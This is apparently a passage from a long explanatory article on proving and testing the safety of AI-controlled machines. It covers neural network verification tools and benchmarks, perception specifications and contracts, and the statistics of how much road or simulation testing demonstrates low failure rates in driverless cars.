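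In a real forest the plan would soon fail. It requires the rangers to count every animal exactly and to release fractions of animals, and it ignores disease and hard winters. In these equations, even a slight miscount sends both populations into endless cycles around the equilibrium. If a population's minimum is close to its equilibrium, the cycles will take the population below that minimum. The rangers also cannot reduce a population that is above its equilibrium. The proof contains no mistake, so a better prover would not help.

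AI can now propose assumptions too. In a second experiment, Kabra and colleagues removed some of the starting conditions from the five problems and had the system work out conditions under which a safe strategy exists. It succeeded on four. A designer can learn from these conditions what the machine needs to be safe. But the system chooses conditions that make the theorem provable, so somebody still has to take measurements at the plant to check whether they hold.

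## Verifying the neural network inside the machine

Engineers can write a following-distance rule or a barrier function as a formula and reason about it. A neural network is much harder to reason about, because its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of learned numbers, its parameters, which have no obvious individual meaning. To verify a network is to prove a statement of the form

N(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ D,

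where N is the network, D is a region of inputs and S is the set of allowed outputs. For a network that controls a car's brakes, D might be every distance below 25 metres combined with every speed above 20 m/s, and S might be full braking. Verification software looks for a counterexample, an input in D whose output lies outside S. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the statement.

### Why each ReLU unit splits the problem in two

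A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

It passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Verification would be easy without the ReLUs, because everything else in the network is linear, and linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can handle very large linear problems. A ReLU consists of two linear pieces. Its output is z if z is positive and zero if z is negative. Once the software has assumed one case or the other for every unit, it has an ordinary linear program to solve. But the number of possible patterns doubles with each unit, so ten units allow 1,024 and 300 allow 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these patterns can never occur, but the software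 has to find out which.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. This places it among a large family of equally hard problems for which no known method is fast in every case. Their proof turns a type of logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has variables that are either 0 or 1 and a list of n conditions, each requiring at least one of three variables to be 1. A single ReLU can check a condition, because

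1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 if any of the three variables is 1, and 0 if none is. Adding up the results gives n only when every condition holds. (Further units handle negated variables and keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) Software that could always decide quickly whether a network's output can reach n could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly. This is a result about the worst case, however. A network trained to steer an aircraft is not a logic puzzle in disguise, and it may be a good deal easier.

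### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested their algorithm on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table of scores took up more than 2 GB, which was a concern on certified aircraft computers, so the developers explored replacing it with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It has 300 ReLU units and takes as inputs the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It outputs scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

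Reluplex delays splitting as long as possible. It gives every unit a provisional value, allows some ReLU outputs not to match their inputs, and repairs these mismatches one by one. It splits on a unit, treating its two cases separately, only after that unit has needed five repairs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to rule out one of the two cases for all the others. The table shows some of the properties they checked.

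| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
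| If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy with the original table that simulations had already shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The networks were still judged to be fine because they are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. That may be reasonable, but it means people decided what counted as correct after seeing the result.

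Some of the properties are also weaker than they sound. The property about an intruder approaching from straight ahead covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with each aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds they meet in less than a second, and even a "strong" turn changes course by only three degrees per second. The proof therefore covers only situations in which the network's advice, though sensible, comes too late to follow.

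Safety depends on the whole sequence of advice and manoeuvres. An open-loop property relates a single input to a single output, while a closed-loop analysis follows the machine as each output changes the next input. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) used a closed-loop analysis, working backwards from collisions, and found the compressed network unsafe. In part of one encounter it lists, the network advises a weak and then a strong right turn while the distance between the aircraft shrinks from 4,208 to 1,787 feet in 11 seconds. A network can therefore satisfy a list of plausible open-loop properties and still be unsafe in flight.

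### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Newer tools begin with a fast, approximate calculation called bound propagation. They take the range of each input and work out, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each unit's value. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and 3 × ReLU(x) + 2 lies between 2 and 5. If the range for the final output lies inside S, the proof is complete, and it takes little more computation than running the network a few times.

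Often the range is too wide. Consider a tiny network that computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

for x between −1 and 1. Its output is always 0. Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, finds that each term lies between 0 and 1, so it can prove only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. It has lost the information that both terms depend on the same x, and so it allows for one being 1 while the other is 0. This is where conservatism comes from. If S were the range from −0.1 to 0.1, the network would be perfectly safe, but interval arithmetic could not show it. In a deep network, each layer starts from the inflated ranges of the one before. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) speaks of "stupid mistakes" due to severe over-approximation, though it adds that such methods work well in practice.

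Better tools track how each value depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least αx, for any α from 0 to 1. The difference between two copies of ReLU(x) is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. Setting α = ½ cancels the x and leaves ½. By the same reasoning, the difference is at least −½, so the tool has halved the range by choosing a good slope. In a real network, it adjusts many slopes at once, using much the same methods that train networks.

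If the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, both units pass x on unchanged, and x − x is exactly 0. If x is at most 0, both units output 0 and the difference is again 0, so one split completes the proof. Interval arithmetic gains much less from splitting, because for x between 0 and 1 it still gives a range from −1 to 1. It would have to cut that stretch into 100 pieces to show that the output stays within 0.01 of zero.

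Branch-and-bound repeatedly computes bounds and splits the problem into smaller ones. The tool usually looks for a counterexample first, by nudging an input in whichever direction brings the output closer to a violation. If it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole problem. If these are too loose to prove safety, it picks a unit that could still be on either side of zero, creates a subproblem for each case and computes tighter bounds for both. It discards the subproblems it has proved safe and splits the others again. It stops when no subproblems remain, when it finds a counterexample or when it runs out of time. The worst-case running time is still exponential, but a tight bound early on can eliminate billions of combinations at once.

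Tools can also split the input ranges, which works well for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Tools for image networks therefore mostly split on units.

### What the best tools can verify in 2026

Researchers have compared their verification tools in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round. The main track had 3,373 problems, on networks ranging from 100 parameters to 138 million. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds per problem for small sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest network. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems,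 or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

Verification has become much faster since Reluplex. Katz and colleagues needed about ten days of computing for their ten ACAS Xu properties and left five cases open. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems under a limit of 116 seconds per problem, or at most six hours for the full set. Faster hardware accounts for some of the speedup.

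The 94 percent depends on which problems people submitted, so it does not apply to neural networks in general. Almost a third of the problems concerned sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled every one. Without those problems, its share falls to 91 percent. Some contributors also removed problems that were too easy or for which they already knew a counterexample.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some allow only a single pixel to change. But it settled only 123 of 200 problems on two vision transformers with around 70,000 parameters each. Transformers use attention, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and tight bounds on such products are hard to compute. On networks that recognise traffic signs, α,β-CROWN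 found counterexamples to 36 of 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

The tools have bugs. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. ACT also reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but a false proof there would probably go unnoticed, because the people who set these problems had removed almost every image with a known counterexample. Two researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code write another tool, Vibecheck, over two months. It came second, with 3,108 problems settled and no wrong answers. Another program can check the AI-written Lean proofs of barrier functions, but competition tools don't have to supply such a proof with their results. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

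Another way to make proofs easier is to train the network with verification in mind, but this lowers its accuracy. One of the competition's problem sets uses networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. If each colour value may change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255, a typical network classifies 84 percent of the unaltered photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that the answer stays correct for 66 percent. If the limit is 8 steps, the figures are 57 and 35 percent.

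The models that now control robots and cars from camera images are far larger. OpenVLA, a 2024 robot model that turns images and a written instruction into movements, has about seven billion parameters, and Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1 has about ten billion. Both have 50 to 70 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and at least 100,000 times as many as the small transformers that α,β-CROWN could only partly verify. Even some add-ons to robot models are larger than any network in the competition. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) uses models with 250 million to one billion parameters to choose among the actions a robot might take. These models are called "verifiers", but they only score how well an action fits the instruction and do not prove anything.

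### No formula for a pedestrian

Even if the tools became fast enough for any network, an engineer who wanted to prove that a car's camera system never misses a pedestrian would still have to write down D, the set of all images with a pedestrian in them. Nobody knows how to do this. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that a definition in words doesn't help because it uses further concepts, such as a head or a leg, which need definitions of their own, and the chain never arrives at pixel values. The paper suggests that a wire-frame model of the body could serve as a partial specification, but a person behind a pram or under an umbrella may not fit the frame. *CAMUS* (2019) points to a more basic difficulty. Every grid of numbers from 0 to 255 is technically an image, but very few show anything, and nobody can describe which ones do.

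Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness instead. They start from one photograph x₀ that a person has labelled, and define D as all images in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε. They then prove that the network gives every image in D the same label as x₀. For the transformers in the competition, ε was one step on the scale of 255. Even then, D contains about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images for one small photograph, so no amount of testing could establish what the proof does. But all these images look the same to a person. If the pedestrian moves slightly to the left, many pixels along the outline change by more than one step, so the new image is outside D and the proof does not cover it.

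A thousand such proofs would cover a thousand photographs and their near-copies. The proofs are useful against an attacker who makes tiny changes to an image, but they give little information about the next pedestrian the car will meet. Proofs about camera movement have similar limits so far. In a set of competition problems based on indoor robot vision, the camera typically moved a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems, but a moving robot's camera shakes far more than the camera in those problems.

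A second network can supply the definition in place of the missing formula. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of a driving network f and a separate network g that recognises stop signs. The engineer tries to prove that f brakes whenever g detects a stop sign, a statement precise enough for software to check. But the proof's value depends on how well g recognises stop signs. If g overlooks signs covered in snow, the proof does not cover them, and if g mistakes some patterns of noise for stop signs, the software will report counterexamples that no camera would record. The paper recommends training the two networks on different data so that they do not share blind spots, and suggests that regulators might one day provide reference networks.

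In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues applied a related idea to an Audi network that computes where a car should steer next. They trained a small add-on to recognise a property of the scene from the values in the network's last few layers. They could then analyse those layers alone, under an assumption about the values that reach them. This avoids analysing what can be millions of units, but the assumption and the add-on's accuracy must still be checked by other means.

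### Proofs that include a model of the camera

A simulator can also supply the definition. If an engineer places a pedestrian in a simulated street, the resulting image shows a pedestrian by construction. *CAMUS* is based on this idea. *Generate and Verify* (2020) makes it practical with a network, the decoder, that generates the image from a few meaningful quantities, such as an object's position. The verification software treats the decoder and the perception network as one large network. D is then a range of positions instead of a set of pixel grids, and any counterexample is a position that the decoder can turn into the exact image that causes the error.

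Researchers can add the equations of motion to analyse the closed loop, in which the machine's state determines the image, the image determines the action, and the action determines the next state. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett did this for emergency braking in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). A simulated car starts up to 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, travelling at up to 30 m/s. Twenty times a second, a camera model generates a 32-by-32-pixel image, one network estimates the distance from the image, and another decides how hard to brake. The researchers divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to determine whether each was safe.

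An earlier method had left 38 percent of the cells undecided when the camera model produced grey images. Akinwande and colleagues decided every cell, proving that the car stops in time from every state in 6,536 of them and finding a crash in each of the other 3,464. Better perception or control might have helped in at most a few hundred of those 3,464 cells, because in nearly a third of the starting area the car is already too close to stop. Full braking in this benchmark is 7.93 m/s², so a car travelling at speed v needs v²/15.86 metres.

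The proofs covered one car, one obstacle and images smaller than most phone icons, and they took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor. With colour images, Akinwande and colleagues had settled a little over 80 percent of the cells after 550 hours, and they estimate that the whole task would take about 3,600. For the colour version they also had to replace the original distance-estimating network, which uses attention, with a simpler one. In about ten hours of computing, they could verify 120 cells with the simple network but only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network's average error was 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for the simple one, so the network that is harder to verify is probably the safer choice on the road.

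The proof also depends on the camera model. Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn the car's state and some random numbers into a plausible image. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that GANs are designed to produce varied images, whereas a proof needs a small, well-defined set. A deterministic model avoids this problem by producing exactly one image for each state. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a model leaves out changes in light and weather, which cause much of the difficulty in vision. Their own model for colour images has inputs that represent such physical conditions. It reproduces simulator images it was not trained on more faithfully than the earlier GAN, with less than a hundredth of the parameters.

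Their analysis lets these conditions change freely from one image to the next, so the proofs hold even if the weather changes twenty times a second. Some starting points may fail verification only because of this. A more serious limit is that no theorem connects the camera model to a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested the model on simulated images, so their guarantee also has a simulation gap. If real cameras suffer from glare that the model never produces, the car may crash after starting in a cell that the software has proved safe.

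### Contracts on perception error

A perception contract is an assumption about how far the perception system's estimate can be from the truth. The engineer proves that the machine is safe as long as the assumption holds. The car in the earlier example needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Under a contract that limits the error in its distance estimate to two metres, the car is safe if it starts full braking when the estimate falls to 27 metres. The proof doesn't require a model of images or a definition of an obstacle in terms of pixels, and it would still apply if the manufacturer replaced the network with another that met the same contract.

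According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated aircraft landing, and have used them to prove, for example, that a car stays within its lane. The paper proposes a controller that identifies, at each moment, the states compatible with the sensor readings and acts on the riskiest one. This makes the car cautious when its perception is poor, though somewhat more cautious than necessary.

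The weak point is the contract, because real perception systems and their surroundings are so complex that the researchers check by experiment whether the system meets it. In the braking example, ten thousand images with errors below two metres would not rule out a five-metre error in the next one, and a single late estimate can cause a crash. A looser contract is more likely to hold, but it makes the car brake earlier. If the contract allowed errors of 20 metres, the car would have to brake fully at an estimated 45 metres, and it would often stop for obstacles still 65 metres away.

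*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) replaces the fixed limit on errors with a model of the vision system and the machine in which the probability of each next state is known only to lie within a range. It uses this model to compute how likely the machine is to stay safe. A separate step uses data from where the machine is deployed to check whether the model still fits there, for instance in fog or with a new camera.

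## How much real-world testing a low failure rate requires

When engineers cannot prove that a perception system meets its contract, or that a whole car stays within its acceptable failure rate, they have to test. They can calculate how many tests they need with the same rule that gave the commuter 96 percent confidence after 30 trains.

### The zero-failure formula

By the commuter's rule, n independent trials without a failure give confidence C = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ that the failure rate is below p. Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives the number of trials needed:

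n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and for 95 percent confidence ln(0.05) is about −3, so the tester needs about 3/p trials. Equivalently, after n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is called the "rule of three." If patients have worn an insulin pump for 3,000 days without a severe overdose, the maker can claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about one per 1,000 days.

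The number of failure-free trials needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a system's failure rate is below a given limit is about 3 divided by that limit. Raising the confidence to 99 percent only raises the 3 to 4.6, whereas showing that the rate is below a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

Showing that a system has a modest failure rate takes a manageable amount of testing. For a safety system, the tests are counted in demands, which are occasions on which the system has to act. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives 4,600 failure-free demands for 99 percent confidence in a failure rate of one in 1,000, and 46,000 for one in 10,000. Engineers ran a test on the larger scale for the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. This was feasible because each demand is a short event that a test rig can imitate.

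### Aircraft software and the limits of debugging

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test flight software. If the software is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure. To claim this failure rate with 95 percent confidence, they would need to run the copies for three times as long without a failure. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

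Programmers fix the bugs they find, so they might hope to use the whole history of testing, not just the tests of the final version. Reliability growth models do this by extrapolating the improvement from earlier fixes. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from six programs. One program, A1, failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix, 11 percent after the second and 0.08 percent after the sixth. On the line they fitted, each further fix divides the failure rate by about four.

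A flight control system that reads ten inputs a second reads 360,000 in ten hours, so its failure probability per input has to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. According to the fitted line, A1 reaches that level once the programmers have removed 23 bugs. The 23rd bug causes a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates also make an assumption favorable to the growth model, that a pattern from six fixes continues down to failure rates almost 300 billion times lower.

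Littlewood found the same diminishing returns in real projects. In a command and control system, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Frequent bugs show up early, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In a set of large IBM systems, about a third of the bugs would each appear roughly once in 5,000 years of operation.

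The latest fix may also have introduced a new bug, which a growth model can't detect until the next failure. Littlewood's cautious answer is to treat the program as new after every fix and count only the failure-free operation since then, so the tester has to use the zero-failure formula again.

Redundancy doesn't remove the need for this testing, because separately written programs may not fail independently. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹². But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they saw far more joint failures than independent failures would produce. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everybody. Butler and Finelli point out that proving independence at very low failure rates would take as much testing as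 measuring the system's failure rate directly.

### What a long clean record supports

Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini worked out in 1993 what a feasible test does allow one to claim. After t₀ hours without a failure, they showed, a system has only a 50:50 chance of surviving another t₀ hours. One way to get this result is to treat all failure rates as equally likely before the test. The chance of surviving a further t hours is then

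t₀ / (t₀ + t),

which is one half when t equals t₀. To be 95 percent sure, one can look ahead only t₀/19. A year of clean operation therefore supports 95 percent confidence in the next 19 days. For a ten-hour mission with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, t₀ has to be 10¹⁰ hours, the same figure as Butler and Finelli's.

Sometimes a modest reliability claim is enough. Assessors of the Sizewell B software decided that their evidence supported one failure in 1,000 demands, not the one in 10,000 originally required. Engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found the weaker figure acceptable. The plant also has a much simpler, hard-wired backup.

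Very reliable systems can still exist. Littlewood notes that the service records of several civil aircraft have supported their makers' earlier claims of reliability. But those claims rested on engineering judgement, and equally competent engineers misjudged the Ariane 5 rocket.

### Kalra and Paddock's sums for driverless cars

The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock on how many miles autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The report used the 2013 US rates as benchmarks: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. All the results below are for 95 percent confidence.

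| What the test has to establish | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the benchmark, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20 percent, if it equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the benchmark, if the car is really 20 percent better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

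The zero-failure formula gives the 275 million miles as 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars, so they can cover the required distance in less time.

Estimating the rate itself requires observing enough deaths to average out chance. The 95 percent margin of error on a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x of the count, so a margin of 20 percent requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the fatality rate of human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

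Showing an improvement is harder still. If h is the human rate and λ the car's true rate, the distance is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))².

The 1.645 term limits the risk of wrongly declaring the car better to 5 percent. The 0.842 term gives a car that really is better an 80 percent chance of passing. Dropping the 0.842 term reduces the distance from 11 billion to 5 billion miles, but the better car then passes only half the time. With both terms included, the distance rises to 215 billion miles if the improvement is 5 percent instead of 20 percent.

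The 275 million miles that people often quote as enough test driving is a minimum. The car must cover that distance without a death, and many cars that are safer than human drivers would fail. A car twice as safe has only a 22 percent chance of passing, and a car five times as safe has a 55 percent chance.

### When somebody dies during the test

A test can allow for a death if it is longer. The tester now needs the chance of zero or one death, for a car exactly at the human rate, to be 5 percent. If m is the number of deaths such a car would cause on average over the test, the condition is

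e⁻ᵐ (1 + m) = 0.05,

which gives m = 4.74. Dividing by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 435 million miles, compared with 275 million for a clean record. Two deaths raise it to about 578 million.

The developer has to decide before testing how many deaths to allow. Suppose a company plans to drive 275 million miles without a death, has one, and then extends the test to a total of 435 million miles. A car with the same fatality rate as human drivers now has two ways to pass. It has a 5 percent chance of finishing the first stage without a death, and a 2.6 percent chance of having one death in the first stage and none in the extension. The total risk of a wrong pass is therefore 7.6 percent, and it grows with every further extension.

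### Three assumptions and how they fail

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, the system does not change, and the test conditions match the conditions of use.

Test miles are not independent when one hazard affects many of them at once. Imagine a car that kills people only in ice storms, which strike the test city on one day in 500, but kills enough people in them that its long-run fatality rate is higher than that of human drivers. A very large fleet that drove 275 million miles there in 300 days would have a 55 percent chance of encountering no storm and recording no deaths, whereas under the formula the chance of passing an unsafe car is no more than 5 percent. Adding cars on the same days would not reduce the 55 percent chance.

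*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that if an assessor has even a little doubt that tests are independent, a long run without failures can lower her confidence in a system. In the paper's example, she is 75 percent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. A system that failed at exactly that rate would get through a million demands without a failure about once in 22,000 attempts. After such a run, she has to consider other explanations, such as tests that were all easy in the same way or failures that nobody noticed. A cautious assessor's confidence therefore rises at first and later falls, and in some cases a few failures would have left her more confident than none. The problem largely disappears for software simple enough that it might be perfect, which nobody expects of the AI in a car.

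Philip Koopman, an engineer who has written a book on the safety of embodied AI, first criticizes the RAND calculation on the grounds that every software update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate earlier experience (mailing-list post, Koopman 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). If a fleet drives two million miles between updates and counts only those, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 150 deaths per 100 million miles, about 140 times the human rate. Discarding all earlier miles is surely too strict when an update changes a small part of the software, but deciding whether to release the update then includes deciding how much of the old evidence to keep.

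Most test cars have carried trained drivers who can prevent a crash, so their safety record reflects both the car and the driver. The record also depends on the roads, and Littlewood wrote that there was no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The human death rate used as a benchmark also changes. According to Kalra and Paddock, it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Koopman adds that companies have an incentive to choose a baseline that makes their cars look safer.

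### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure formula leaves out what engineers knew before the test. They may have good simulation results, or a simple emergency brake verified by conventional methods. Bayesian inference can include such knowledge through a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate before the test. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and one chosen for mathematical convenience may be too optimistic. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs she can defend, then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits them.

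Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to Kalra and Paddock's benchmark. Suppose the assessor is 90 percent confident, before any road test, that a car is at least 100 times as safe as human drivers. In the least favourable case, the car is either exactly 100 times as safe, with probability 0.9, or very slightly worse than human drivers, with probability 0.1. The odds are 9 to 1 in its favour, and 95 percent confidence means odds of 19 to 1. After n miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of

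e^((p − ε)n),

where p is the human rate and ε is a hundredth of it. They reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the assessor starts out only 10 percent confident, she needs 476 million.

One objection is that the result depends mostly on the prior. By the same formula, an assessor who starts at 50 percent confidence needs 273 million miles, almost exactly the classical figure, and one who starts at 95 percent needs none. The 69 million miles only slightly more than double the odds. The rest of the final confidence comes from the belief that the car is probably 100 times as safe as a human driver, which is a strong belief to hold before the car has been on the road. Zhao and colleagues accept that how to support such strong beliefs still needs investigation. They defend the method on the grounds that the assessor must state the belief openly, so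 others can challenge it. The method also never supports a claim stronger than the original goal, however many miles the car drives.

If a death occurs during testing, the required mileage depends heavily on the lowest death rate the assessor thinks any car could achieve, and few people could say what that limit should be. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. With one death in the test, the least favourable prior puts the safe car at this limit, where a death would be extremely unlikely. Their formula then requires about 1.6 billion miles, up from 69 million. If the assessor sets the limit at one death in 10¹² miles instead, the formula requires about 920 million.

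The assessor can also use the method to apply evidence from one city to another. Suppose 69 million clean miles have established the claim in one city. If she is 99 percent sure that the car will be at least as safe in a second city, she needs another 19 million miles there. If she is 80 percent sure, she needs about 170 million, because the 20 percent chance that the car is less safe there dominates the calculation.

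A conservative safety calculation, which assumes the worst about everything the assessor leaves open, can still give a more optimistic result when the failure data are less detailed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In one example, it makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. If the log records which kind of error it was, the assessor needs some ten trillion more correct decisions to regain 95 percent confidence. If the log records only "failure", the calculation requires about a thousandth as many.

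### Near misses and disengagements

Since deaths are so rare, it is tempting to count something more common. A near miss might happen thousands of times as often as a death, so a fleet could measure its rate in a few weeks. To get from near misses to deaths, one multiplies:

death rate = near-miss rate × probability that a near miss ends in a death.

The second factor, the probability that a near miss is fatal, is hard to measure. Suppose a car has a near miss every 9,200 miles, and the developer wants to show that fewer than one in 10,000 of them is fatal. Multiplied together, these rates give the human death rate. By the rule of three, the developer needs 30,000 near misses without a death, which takes about 275 million miles, as many as it would need if it counted only deaths. Counting near misses reduces testing only if the developer already knows the probability from another source,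 such as earlier versions of the car or a good model of how crashes develop, and has reason to think it still applies.

Human crash data are a doubtful basis for estimating how often a driverless car's crashes would kill. Kalra and Paddock's benchmarks imply about one death per 174 reported crashes for human drivers, but a driverless car may have a different mix of minor and severe crashes. It could avoid most parking scrapes and still crash at high speed. If a fleet crashed half as often as human drivers but each crash were twice as likely to kill, its death rate would be the same as theirs.

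Some serious crashes also happen without earlier near misses. A car that never recognises a person lying in the road won't brake late or swerve, so its near-miss count will stay low until it kills someone.

For years the most widely published substitute was the disengagement, in which a test car leaves autonomous mode. California's regulation *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies to keep data on every disengagement that followed a detected failure or was needed for safe operation. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted growth models to 51 months of such data from Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, and found the models useful for planning tests.

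Zhao and colleagues argued a year later that disengagements are unreliable evidence of safety. A nervous driver takes over when nothing is wrong, and an inattentive one misses a real danger that, by luck, causes no harm. As the car improves, drivers trust it more and watch it less, so disengagements can fall even if the danger does not. A company under pressure to report a low number can also tell its drivers to intervene less. And a downward trend over many versions is weak evidence about the latest one, which may be worse than its predecessor.

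California has now abandoned the measure. Its last annual release under the old system, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), covered more than nine million test miles. The department adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies had been overreporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety. Under the new rules, a takeover counts only if it follows a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. Companies also report hard braking and immobilised vehicles, according to *Officer.com*'s *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

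Hard braking is a better measure in one respect, because a sensor can record it without human judgement. But a company could reduce it by making its cars brake more gently, which might cause more crashes. To check whether hard braking predicts crashes, researchers can see whether software versions or cities with more of it later have more crashes per mile. A few million miles per version or city may be enough to test this for minor crashes. There is too little data on deaths to do the same, which is why people looked for a substitute measure.

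## Estimating rare failures in simulation

Unlike road testing, simulation puts nobody at risk and lets a company test thousands of cars at once. But failures are just as rare in a faithful simulation as on the road, so a tester who only copies ordinary traffic uses nearly all the computing time on trips without failures.

### What plain random sampling costs

The simplest method, known as Monte Carlo, draws n scenarios at random, each as often as it really occurs, and divides the number of failures by n. If the true failure probability is p, the tester expects np failures, with a typical random variation of √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the variation by the expected number gives the relative error:

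√((1 − p) / (np)).

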